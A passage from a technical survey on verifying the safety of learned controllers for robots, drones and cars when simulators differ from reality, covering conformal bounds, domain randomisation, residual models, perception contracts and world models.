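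It is also unclear how the controller could have come from this bound. The design method treats the gap as a disturbance that can take any value up to the bound at every step. The TurtleBot travels at most 1 cm per step, so a controller couldn't guarantee avoiding an obstacle if a disturbance could push the robot 11 cm towards it each time. Even the recomputed bound of 2.2 cm would be too large. The comparison of 44 collisions with none still shows that ignoring random variation is dangerous, but it isn't clear from the published numbers why the new controller did better.

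### Conformal prediction for whole runs

Another approach is to treat each run as one sample and record only its largest error. Steps within a run can then depend on each other in any way, because the probability refers to the whole run.

Conformal prediction turns a set of such errors into a bound. Suppose engineers have the largest error from each of 99 runs and are about to make another run. If all 100 runs are drawn independently from the same distribution, the new run's largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the 99 earlier errors. In general, with K earlier runs and an allowed failure rate α, the bound is the error with rank (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest, whatever the shape of the distribution.

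The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have collected. For a particular set, the true figure typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. With 10,000 runs, the difference shrinks to about 0.2 points.

In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) estimate reachable sets for simulators whose equations are unavailable or too complicated to analyse. They train a neural network to predict a whole run from its starting state, then compute the set of all runs it can predict from the allowed starting states. They use conformal prediction to calculate how much to enlarge this set so that it contains a new simulated run with the desired probability.

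An earlier version of the method bounded the error in each variable at each step separately. With 12 variables and 100 steps, a 95% guarantee for the whole run would require a 99.996% guarantee for each of 1,200 errors, which makes the bounds very wide. Hashemi and colleagues weight each error and take the largest weighted error in the run, so they need only one 95% bound. The weights also put metres and radians on a common scale, and they are trained to keep the final set small.

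### When reality has a different distribution

The ranking argument fails if the earlier runs come from a simulator and the new one comes from a real machine. Hashemi and colleagues repair it by assuming that the distribution of real traces is within some distance τ of the simulated one. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If τ is 3% and an error has a 2% chance of exceeding some level in simulation, it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding that level in reality. So for a 95% guarantee about the real machine, engineers use the 98% level from the simulator, plus a small correction for the finite number of runs.

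If τ is as large as the allowed failure rate, the method gives no bound. To guarantee that a dangerous error happens in at most one run in a million, engineers would have to know that the simulator gets the probability of every event right to within one in a million. The method doesn't estimate τ. Hashemi and colleagues list it as a parameter that the user specifies, so the method still relies on the discrepancy premise, now as an assumption about probabilities.

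Real shifts can be far too large for this repair. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) reports that regions calibrated to contain the true orientation in 90% of synthetic images did so in only 9–27% of real ones. The total variation distance between the synthetic and real error distributions must therefore be at least 0.63, well above the allowed failure rate of 0.10.

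Several newer methods make the same kind of assumption. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses it to predict whether a running system will break a rule. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that overrides a learned controller when the lowest robustness in the predicted range falls below zero. If the real shift is larger than assumed, the range may be too narrow and the override may come too late.

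Total variation also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If a simulated robot always stops at exactly 1 m and the real one always stops at 1.001 m, τ takes its largest possible value, 1, even though the two differ by only 1 mm. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes an alternative based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows every error to change by a small amount and a small share of errors to change by any amount. The bound uses a higher level from the simulator, as before, and adds the small amount. It handles the 1 mm offset well, but engineers have to justify two numbers instead of one.

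A change of controller can also shift the distribution, even if the simulator is perfect. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the states into regions and calibrates a bound for each. It assumes that the distribution of errors at each state stays the same, and uses a Lipschitz constant to limit how much the errors vary within a region. The assumption is reasonable when only the controller has changed, but it would not justify using simulator errors to predict errors on a real road, where the errors at the same state may differ.

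### Stochastic conformance

*Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) returns to measuring the distance between traces. It defines two systems as conformant if, given the same input, their traces stay within δ of each other with probability at least 1 − α. The input can include the starting state and physical quantities such as mass. To estimate δ, engineers run both systems on many random inputs, record the largest difference between the two traces for each input, and apply conformal prediction to those differences.

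The safety argument then works much as it does with a bound that always holds. Suppose a simulated car stays at least 1.2 m from a pedestrian in 99% of runs, and the real trace stays within 0.5 m of the simulated one in 95% of pairs. At worst, the 1% and the 5% don't overlap, so the real car stays at least 0.7 m from the pedestrian in at least 94% of runs. The same subtraction works for robustness values in signal temporal logic.

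The bound does not show how far apart the traces are in the other 5% of pairs, so Qin and colleagues also estimate the average distance in the worst few per cent. In one of their examples, a model of a simple vehicle with two different controllers, the traces stayed within 0.71 of each other in 95% of pairs, and the average distance in the worst 5% was only slightly larger, at 0.79. This estimate requires an upper limit on the distance, which the engineer has to choose.

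Stochastic conformance can give very loose bounds. In the same example, the first controller had a robustness of at least 0.30 in 95% of runs, so the theorem guarantees only 0.30 − 0.71 = −0.41 for the second controller. Because this bound is negative, it doesn't show whether the second controller breaks the rule. The second controller actually had a robustness of at least 0.11 in 95% of runs.

These bounds are conservative partly because they are estimated from runs whose random variation is independent. For example, if a system and its simulator are identical, and their output is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 m, two independent outputs will often differ, and the 95% bound on the difference is 0.78 m. Reachset conformance would require no margin here, because both have the same reachable set.

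Qin and colleagues also compared two learned lane-keeping controllers in CARLA during a 180-degree left turn. The car had to stay within 2.25 m of the lane centre, and the bound on the difference between the two controllers' traces was 1.88 m. A safety result for one controller would therefore apply to the other only if the first kept the car within 0.37 m of the centre. The runs started up to 1 m from the centre, so most of them failed this condition immediately.

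They offer a stricter definition for inputs whose distribution is unknown, such as an attacker's actions, which requires the traces to stay close even under the worst input. To estimate it, they test a grid of inputs and add a Lipschitz term, as in a simulation-gap function. For the simple vehicle, they divided the starting states into 25 cells and ran 650 trajectories in each. The resulting bound of 0.82 held in at least 99.9% of new runs, above the 90% target.

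All of the case studies compare simulated systems, usually one machine with two controllers. The definition also allows the second system to be a real machine, which would remove the need to guess τ. Engineers would need real runs with the same controller, in conditions drawn from the same distribution as in deployment, so runs on dry roads in summer would not support a bound for winter.

The number of real runs limits how reliable these bounds can be. Conformal prediction needs at least 19 pairs of real and simulated runs for a 95% bound, 99 pairs for a 99% bound, and 999,999 pairs for a bound that fails in at most one run in a million. Extra simulated runs can't compensate for too few real ones, because the chance that the discrepancy exceeds its bound is added to the chance of failure in simulation.

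## Randomised and corrected simulators for drones and robots

Most of the engineers behind the best-known learned controllers for drones and robots trained them in a simulator whose physics they varied at random or corrected with measurements, then tried them on the real machine. They didn't estimate a bound on the discrepancy between the simulator and the machine.

### Training on many simulators at once

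Domain randomisation trains a controller in a simulator whose settings change from run to run. Engineers choose a range for each setting, such as a walking robot's mass, friction, sensor noise or the delay before a motor responds, and the computer draws values from these ranges. They then train the controller to get the highest average score across the resulting simulators. The aim, in the words of *Learning When to Stop* (2026), is that "the real world falls within the training support", which is the set of simulators that the ranges can produce.

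In conformance terms, a randomised simulator is a non-deterministic model. Its reachable set at any moment is the union of the reachable sets of all its versions, so widening a randomisation range can't shrink it. Reachset conformance testing would check that these sets contain measurements of the real machine, but engineers who use domain randomisation usually don't check this.

The ranges often depend on something other than the conditions a real robot might meet. When OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube in 2019, it widened the ranges as the controller improved, according to the survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026). The final ranges therefore depended on what the controller could handle. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) reports "coverage", the share of the simulated range in which a controller scores above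 a threshold, so a controller could have 100% coverage even if the range leaves out the real robot.

*From Imitation to Refinement* (2024), a study of robotic assembly, comes closer to a containment check. It plots the positions commanded in real and simulated demonstrations and finds that the simulated positions mostly cover the real ones. But it compares only commands, and the same command can move a real part differently from a simulated one.

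### Errors that no range includes

Randomising a simulator's parameters, even over a very wide range, may not reproduce the real system's behaviour. The simulator for the cart described earlier leaves out a drift of up to 0.3 m/s. Suppose engineers replace its equation, dx/dt = −2x + u, with dx/dt = −kx + u and draw k from between 1 and 3. If the cart starts at x = 0 and receives no command, every simulated cart stays at 0, while the real one can drift almost 0.15 m. Widening the range of k doesn't help, because no value of k reproduces the drift. Adding a random push that lasts for the whole run would help, if the push can be as strong as the drift.

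*Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) suggests that training with random disturbances matters in practice. It compared controllers for a drifting car, each trained with different parts of the randomisation removed, over 100 simulated runs each around a figure of eight. The controller trained with full randomisation succeeded in 75% of runs and the one trained without random disturbances in 80%, but only the first worked on the real car. The five-point difference could easily be chance, but an engineer who chose by simulated success would have picked the controller that failed on the real car.

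As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove a bound that shows what is missing. They assign a cost to unsafe behaviour and require the expected total to stay within a budget. The real expected cost is at most the average simulated cost plus

γL/(1 − γ) × the average per-step gap.

Here γ is the discount factor from the simulation lemma, and L limits how sharply the expected future cost changes with the state. The gap is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. Small offsets therefore count as small errors, unlike in the simulation lemma. With γ = 0.99, the gap is multiplied by 99L.

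Nobody can calculate this gap without data from the real robot. SPiDR instead runs several randomised simulators from the same state and penalises the controller where their predictions differ. This can fail for the cart. At x = 0 with no command, all the simulators make the same prediction, so the penalty is zero, but the real cart drifts. The safety guarantee therefore depends on an assumption that excludes such cases.

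As and colleagues tested controllers on a remote-controlled race car (five trials) and a Unitree Go1 quadruped (ten trials). Controllers trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within the cost budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both real machines. Those trained with SPiDR stayed within it on both. Fifteen trials are too few to establish a low failure rate, but they show that a controller can pass in randomised simulators and still fail on the real machine.

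### When randomisation is enough

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) bounds the score a randomised controller can lose compared with the best controller for the real machine. Suppose there are M simulators, one of which matches reality exactly, and some controller loses at most C in each. The randomised controller has the best average score across the simulators, so its average loss is at most C and its total loss is at most MC. Since no loss can be negative, its loss in reality is also at most MC.

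The rest of the proof constructs a controller for which C is small. This controller needs memory because it learns about its surroundings as it runs. With M fixed, the loss over H steps then grows roughly as √H, so the loss per step shrinks as runs get longer.

The proof assumes that the machine can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time. Chen and colleagues note that this is reasonable for a robot arm, which can always move back. The assumption fails for a drone that has hit a wall, and without it the loss can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. The theorem therefore provides little assurance about the irreversible accidents that matter most for safety.

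When settings vary continuously, the bound is also divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality. Doubling the ranges of ten independent settings cuts this probability by a factor of 1,024 and makes the bound about a thousand times looser. A useful guarantee therefore requires simulators close to reality to make up a reasonable share of the training, not just to fall within the ranges.

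*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) states that all known bounds of this kind require, at a minimum, that the set of possible actions be finite, which would exclude most motors. This claim overlooks work on linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and command plus noise, and the cost is quadratic.

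In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) run N experiments on a real linear system, calculate a region that probably contains its true parameters, and randomise the simulator's parameters evenly over that region. With enough data, the extra cost compared with the best controller falls in proportion to 1/N, which is the best possible rate. Robust control, which designs for the worst case in the region, has a looser bound for large N but needs less data before its guarantee applies. Fujinami and colleagues couldn't prove a similarly low data requirement for randomisation, because a controller that does well on average over the region might still do very badly on the real system.

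This approach provides the containment check that is usually missing, but only if the real system is linear. Fujinami and colleagues leave open what happens when no choice of parameters matches reality, even though they consider robustness to this problem a key reason for the method's success in robotics. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) has the same limitation. It proves that a distribution of simulator settings fitted to recorded data converges to the true setting as the data grows, but it assumes that a true setting exists.

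Controllers for linear systems can need memory too. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, consider the system x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t), where a is either 1.1 or −1.1. The controller u(t) = kx(t) stabilises this system only if a + k lies between −1 and 1, and no k achieves this for both values of a. But u(t) = −0.21x(t−1), which uses the previous state, works for both. Their proof that training finds the best controller of this kind requires the randomised systems to be close together, so it is more likely to apply when the randomisation range is narrow.

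### The price of a wide range

An example from the 2025 paper shows the harm excessive width can do. The real system is x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + u(t) plus noise, and the cost per step is x² + 1000u². An engineer who estimates the coefficient of x(t) as 1.01 and designs for exactly that value gets u = −0.0424x. The loop then multiplies x by 1.0076 at every step, so it is unstable.

A controller that works for every coefficient from 1.0 to 1.1 avoids this. Designing for the upper end of that range gives a control cost on the real system only about 30% higher than the best controller's. If the range runs from 0.3 to 1.8, k must lie between −1.3 and −0.8, and every such controller has more than six times the control cost of the best one. Both ranges include the real system's coefficient, but the wider one requires a controller that reacts far too strongly.

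Drone racing shows a similar trade-off. *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025) trained one network to fly both 3-inch and 5-inch quadcopters, at up to 10 m/s in real flights. The network performed slightly worse than networks tuned for each drone but transferred better between drones. Some randomisation helped the controllers work on real drones, but too much made them slower. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns that wide ranges make learning harder and can make controllers more conservative.

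SPiDR's slower, more cautious controller also scored better on the real race car, because the ordinary randomised one often overshot its target.

Some randomisation brings no benefit. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) trained controllers for a quadruped with and without it, and found that it didn't help in most simulated robustness tests, even against changes in the randomised quantities. Delay was the exception. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) found that randomising the strength of the motors' response had no clear benefit on the real robot. Engineers probably do better to find out which errors matter than to randomise everything.

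### Correcting the simulator with measurements

Residual modelling uses real data to reduce the error itself. If f(s, a) is the simulator's prediction of the next state from state s and command a, engineers fit a correction g so that

next state ≈ f(s, a) + g(s, a),

usually by minimising the average squared error over recorded steps. They then train the controller in the corrected simulator. *World Translation* (2026) distinguishes this from residual-action methods, which change the command that goes into the simulator so that the simulated result matches the real one.

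A small average error isn't a discrepancy bound, and engineers usually fit g to recordings of an earlier controller, not the finished one.

The quadruped ANYmal is an early success of this approach. Its twelve joints have springs between motor and limb, which make them hard to model. For *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues recorded less than four minutes of motion, during which the feet followed wave-like paths and people pushed the robot. They trained a small network to predict each joint's torque from its recent position errors and speeds, and added it to the simulator.

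Controllers trained with this simulator worked on the real robot:

- One followed joystick commands for five minutes without a failure.
- Another ran at 1.5 m/s, 25% faster than the robot's previous record. It had reached 1.58 m/s in simulation.
- A third got the robot back on its feet from all nine starting positions tested, after some adjustment.

Without the learned joint model, the controllers let the robot fall before it completed a single step, even with a conventional model that Hwangbo and colleagues had tuned for more than a week.

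They also repeated the error measurement with the trained controllers, which few of these studies seem to do. The average torque error was 0.740 Nm on data held back from the original recordings and 0.966 Nm on data from the new controllers, an increase of about 30%. Such an increase is expected when a controller visits new states. The higher error was still far below the 5.74 Nm error of a model with ideal motors.

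Hwangbo and colleagues combined the learned model with randomisation, training on 30 versions of the robot. They expected errors of up to about 20% in its inertial properties but varied the masses by only 15% either way, so they weren't trying to guarantee that the range contained the real robot. The controllers still worked for over three months, through changes that included about 2 kg of equipment and a joint spring three times as stiff. These trials are good evidence of robustness, but nobody converted the torque errors into a bound on the robot's motion. That would be hard because a slightly late footstep changes the forces abruptly.

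### The Swift racing drone

Swift, a drone that raced human champions, relied on residual models without randomising its dynamics. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, first trained a controller in an ordinary simulator. They then used it to fly the drone around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while external cameras recorded the drone's true position.

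They fitted two corrections using data from these flights. One predicted the missing acceleration by averaging its values at the five most similar recorded moments. The other generated realistic errors in the drone's estimate of its position, speed and orientation. They trained the controller further with both corrections before the races.

Each race was three laps of a 75 m track with seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25:

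| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift also set the fastest race time, by half a second. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two came from flying too slowly. The observation premise of the safety argument failed because Swift received no information about its opponent, so even a perfect model of its own flight wouldn't have prevented the four losses that followed collisions with the opponent.

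Swift lost eight of its 25 races to collisions, which is acceptable in a sport that rewards risk but would be terrible for a delivery drone. Kaufmann and colleagues report race results and comparisons in simulation, but they don't bound the discrepancy between the simulator and the real drone. They also warn that Swift can fail if the track looks different from how it did in training, for example because the lighting has changed.

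In the simulated comparisons, a controller trained with domain randomisation couldn't complete a lap once the test included realistic aerodynamics or perception errors, but Swift could. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because only Swift had learned from real flights. When they gave the other methods the same data on perception errors, those methods improved, but Swift was still the only one to finish reliably.

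### Drones, legged robots and humanoids since 2025

Another drone, MonoRace, has since beaten three former human world champions, as DeGeurin (2026) reports in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*. According to 张 (2026), in *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*, the drone reached 100 km/h at the 2025 race in Abu Dhabi, using a single camera and a small network that sends 500 commands a second directly to the motors. The evidence is again a race result, but this race was a harder test of transfer than Swift's. The organisers supplied both the drone and the track, whereas Swift's developers had fitted their corrections on the track where it raced.

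Other drones update their corrections from recent flight data. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) trains a network to predict the difference between measured and calculated acceleration, then quickly adapts the controller. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) also learns a correction online by minimising its one-step prediction error. Such updates can handle a change in the wind or the load, but they can invalidate a bound measured beforehand.

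*Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team* (2026) extends residual models to swarms by fitting a correction for one drone at a time. It fits this correction to data from a more detailed simulator instead of real flights, so that simulator's error remains. The correction also doesn't account for the other drones, so it can't represent the air that one drone pushes down onto another.

The survey describes a 2018 project on a quadruped robot in which randomising the dynamics wasn't enough. The engineers first had to improve the joint model, and then randomised only the remaining uncertainty. Newer work still concentrates on the joints. *Contact-UAN* (2026) learns a correction for a humanoid's joints from 6.5 minutes of real walking, and reports better transfer to other movements in which forces and impacts matter. It notes that simple joint models may be good enough for slow movements but not for jumping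 or landing.

*RACER* (2026), which races a wheeled quadruped, has little real data, so it trains its correction network on simulated data first and then adjusts a limited part of the network to hardware data. When the two kinds of data conflict, training on both at once can make the network predict an average that is wrong for both the simulator and the hardware.

*ASAP* (2025) uses a residual-action model, trained by reinforcement learning, to make a simulated humanoid reproduce real recordings. The real Unitree G1 robot then performed jumps and kicks with tracking errors up to 52.7% smaller. Like R-CARLA's percentages, this figure does not bound how far the robot might stray.

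*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports one of the larger sets of real trials. It tested a controller 500 times on a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot, in a laboratory laid out like the simulation. The robot reached its goal in 90.0% of these trials, down from 98.3% in simulation, while the safety rate barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. This drop in success is less serious than a drop in safety would have been.

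The study also computes reachable sets for the network's speed and turning commands, but not for the robot's position. The set for turning was about 14% wider on the real robot. If the safety rate counts whole trials, four of the 500 were unsafe, and the true rate of unsafe trials in that laboratory could be as high as about 2%.

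## Cameras, lidar and learned world models

A simulator that models a drone's motion accurately can still mislead developers if its camera images are wrong, since a drone such as Swift can fail when only the lighting changes. Engineers can state the discrepancy premise for motion in metres, but there is no accepted distance between two images that predicts how differently a network will act on them.

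### Why pixel distances mislead

The usual way to compare two images is to subtract them pixel by pixel, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using 8 × 16-pixel greyscale images. They note that changing a single pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1, the same as changing all 128 pixels by 9% of the full range. The first change might erase part of the runway's centreline, while the second might come from a passing cloud.

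The size of a change in an image's pixels does not show how dangerous the change is. Katz and colleagues cite earlier work that found sequences of small, bounded image noise that could make a network steer the aircraft off the runway. Larger pixel changes can be harmless, as when the camera turns by one degree, which moves every edge in the image but hardly changes what it shows. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out that limits on pixel changes miss the simple structure of many real effects, so they instead calculate how the image changes with the camera's position. This works when the geometry of the scene is known exactly, but Katz and colleagues say it often isn't in complicated settings.

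Lidar has the same problem. A beam that just hits the corner of a wall may return a distance of 2 m, but if the sensor moves a centimetre to the side, the beam may miss the wall and return 20 m. Engineers can calculate the distances that ideal beams would return, but *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) notes that these calculations leave out real effects such as reflected beams.

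### Comparing estimates instead of images

Many machines process images in two stages. A perception network estimates a few quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead, and a controller turns the estimates into commands. Geng and colleagues write the estimate as

y = g(x) + v,

where g(x) is the true value and v is the perception error. This error is in metres or degrees, so engineers can bound it and treat it as a disturbance. If the car ahead is 20 m away and the error is at most 1.5 m, a reachability tool has to consider the controller's response to every estimate from 18.5 to 21.5 m.

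In principle, this removes the need for realistic simulated images, because engineers can measure v on the real machine and add errors of that size in simulation. However, measuring v requires a second, more accurate measurement of the state, and a single network that turns pixels directly into steering commands has no intermediate estimate to check.

### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois calls such a bound a perception contract. An early version, in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), gave a set of possible estimates for each true value. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract as a function M that assigns a set of estimates M(x) to each true state x and meets two conditions:

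1. Conformance: in every state and environment considered, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
2. Correctness: the machine stays safe if the controller may receive any estimate in M(x).

If both conditions hold for every state the machine can reach, the machine is safe. Engineers can prove the second condition with reachability tools, but they can only test the first.

Li and colleagues learn the contract from samples. One regression gives the centre of M(x), and another gives a radius large enough to include the desired share of estimates. To know that share to within ε with confidence 1 − p, they use

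n = −ln(p)/(2ε²)

samples. With ε = 1% and p = 0.1%, n is about 34,500. (Strictly, the formula needs samples that played no part in fitting the contract, but with so many samples this probably matters little.) If the reachable set under the contract leaves the safe region, the algorithm divides the starting states, discards environments in which perception is poor, and learns a new contract.

The first test was a simulated aircraft landing from 2.3 km away. A network finds key points on the runway in each camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into a position. After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a set of lighting conditions for which it could prove safety under the contract. The set excluded very dim and very bright light, but also some conditions of normal brightness in which sun glare hid the key points. Of ten simulated landings in excluded conditions, eight broke the safety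 rule.

The proof assumes that every estimate satisfies the contract, but only 92.4% of the samples did. In 30 new simulated landings, 98.6% did, or about 14 violations per landing. All 30 landings were safe and only one left the computed reachable set, so the occasional bad estimate seems to do little harm. But since the proof's assumption doesn't hold, the evidence of safety comes from those 30 landings, which rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

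The second test used a racing drone, whose position estimates were less reliable. Li and colleagues lowered the target to 70% and achieved 72.4%. All 20 simulated flights within the accepted range of fog and light were safe, and 19 of 20 outside it were unsafe. The contracts seem most useful for finding which conditions are safe. Li and colleagues warn that the guarantees hold only if the distribution of samples stays the same in deployment.

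Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use contracts in reverse while the machine is running. Their method computes which true states could have produced a given estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. If a camera in fog reports a gap of 30 m and the true gap could be as small as 22 m, the car brakes as if it were 22 m. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios where the original system was unsafe, this prevented the violation in 33 and increased the average completion time by 2.8%. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 violations to learned sets of possible states that sometimes left out the true one.

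### Error bounds that depend on the state

A conformal bound on the largest error in a whole run avoids the problem of 14 violations per landing, but one number for every state is wasteful. A lidar system may be accurate in a straight corridor and poor near a corner. Geng and colleagues therefore calculate separate bounds:

1. Run the machine many times with the finished controller, and record its true states and its estimates.
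2. Divide the states into regions, and find the largest error in each region during each run.
3. Use conformal prediction to bound that error in each region. The allowed failure rates for the regions add up to 5%.
4. Compute the reachable set, using each region's bound while the machine is there.

The resulting sets contain an entire new run with at least 95% probability. An optimiser chooses the regions so that the sets stay small.

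One test system was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from artificially blurred images. With seven regions, the reachable sets were about 21% smaller than with the best time-varying bounds, but computing them took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the time-varying bounds. The second test system was a simulated tenth-scale racing car turning a corner with a 21-beam lidar. The reachable sets stayed 20.95 cm from the walls, only a centimetre more than with the best time-varying bounds. In 2,000 test runs, the errors stayed within the bounds 97.5% of the time.

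The method assumes the equations of motion are known, and the racing car's equations leave out slipping. It also assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, with the same controller. Recordings from a clean corridor would be weak evidence about a corridor with a glass door. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats this mismatch as a separate problem and adds a step that checks the guarantee against the setting where the machine will operate.

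### Generated images in place of the camera

Another approach keeps the images but generates them with a network small enough to analyse. Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from the training images. Their generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two extra numbers for differences such as the position of the dashes. Connecting its output to the steering network gives a combined network with four inputs instead of 128, so tools for ordinary neural-network loops can handle it.

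They divided the aircraft's possible states into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering angle in each cell over every image the generator could produce. They used these bounds to work out which cells the aircraft could enter next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. If that error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft gets close to the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

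The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To see how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues searched for the generated image closest to each training image, but they measured closeness in pixels, which brings back the original problem. The 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed a single 200 m stretch of runway. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) note in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that the originals were colour images of 200 × 360 pixels. Reducing them to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels made verification feasible, but it cut each image from 216,000 numbers to 128.

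Newer generators are more accurate. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the unexplained extra inputs with physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. The paper compares generated images with simulator images not used in training. The table shows their structural similarity, which measures how closely the local patterns in two images match and is 1 for identical images.

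| Scene | Best earlier generator | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, greyscale | 0.855 | 0.904 |
| Emergency braking, greyscale | 0.449 | 0.713 |
| Emergency braking, colour | 0.489 | 0.823 |

Akinwande and colleagues also improved the verification method. In the greyscale braking problem, a car must stop before an obstacle, and a grid of 10,000 cells covers its starting distances and speeds. Earlier work had left 38% of the cells undecided. Using the earlier generator, Akinwande and colleagues proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464, which took 1,043 GPU-hours. Most of these failures are unavoidable, because in roughly 32% of the grid even full braking would not stop the car in time. For colour images, they have decided over 80% of the cells with their own model, though with a simpler perception network than the original benchmark's.

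Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera it replaces. Like Katz and colleagues, they also ran the perception network on generated images and camera images and compared its estimates, which is a more relevant check than image similarity. This gives a difference in metres, but a safety proof would need a worst-case bound on that difference, and both studies compare the estimates only on sampled images.

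### Semi-probabilistic guarantees

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, do include the generator's error in the proof. They assume that every real image lies within a distance ε of some image that the generator can produce for the same state. Each step of the reachability calculation then covers all images within ε of a generated one. The guarantee is worst-case over images but probabilistic over starting states. If the tool proves V of N random starting states safe for a fixed number of steps, then with confidence 1 − p the true share of safe starting states is at least

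V/N − √(ln(2/p)/(2N)).

With 2,000 states and 95% confidence, the second term is about 3 percentage points, so the guarantee can never exceed 97%.

This method has been used to train controllers that are easier to verify. They were tested on simulated aircraft taxiing, simulated lane following, a simulated drone and a physical tenth-scale car in a miniature city. In all four tests, they had much higher guaranteed safety probabilities than controllers from three other safe-training methods.

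The weak point is ε, because the theorem requires it to bound the error on every image, including ones nobody has recorded. Ma and colleagues test this assumption by searching for the generator inputs that best reproduce each test image, and report a small average squared error. The search can miss the best inputs, so it may overstate the error on those images. But an average can also hide a missing object, since changing one pixel of an 8 × 16 image from white to black raises its mean squared error by less than 0.01. For the physical car, they adapted the generator using only 400 hand-labelled images. They acknowledge that the method is still limited to greyscale images of fairly low resolution.

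### Neural rendering and world models

Commercial simulators need much more detailed images than these, and developers increasingly generate them with networks trained on recordings. In neural rendering, a network learns one real place from photographs. Li and colleagues built their drone simulator from a neural radiance field, a network that predicts the colour and density at each point in a scene. A computer can then render views from positions where no camera stood, although surfaces that the cameras barely captured are largely guesswork. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a broader version of this idea that turns real robots and their surroundings into simulations and produces many variations of each task.

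A world model instead learns to predict what the sensors will record next from earlier recordings and the machine's actions. NVIDIA (2026) released several for driving and robotics in November. According to *NVIDIA, 행동과 제어 입력에 반응해 다음 장면을 생성하는 Cosmos 3 월드 시뮬레이션* (2026), a Korean summary of the technical report, NVIDIA started with a model that generates a whole video at once and retrained it to generate short pieces in order. Each piece depends on the controller's latest action, which closes the loop. Other traffic should react too, and *BirdDreams* (Dobler, 2026) describes a model from NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST in which it does.

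A learned world model generates each new piece of video from the previous ones, so errors can build up much as per-step gaps do. Older models soon lost the information about anything that left the picture. *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* reports that Genie 3, the Google DeepMind model on which Waymo built its own, shows an object as it looked before when the camera turns back to it.

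Making these models faster also makes them less accurate. NVIDIA's interactive driving model can run in real time on one processor, but only with a single camera. With seven cameras and lidar, it runs at 16.7 frames per second on 16 processors. Its images and lidar scans score worse than those of the slower model it was derived from, and its video quality and the agreement between its cameras are worse than even an earlier generation's.

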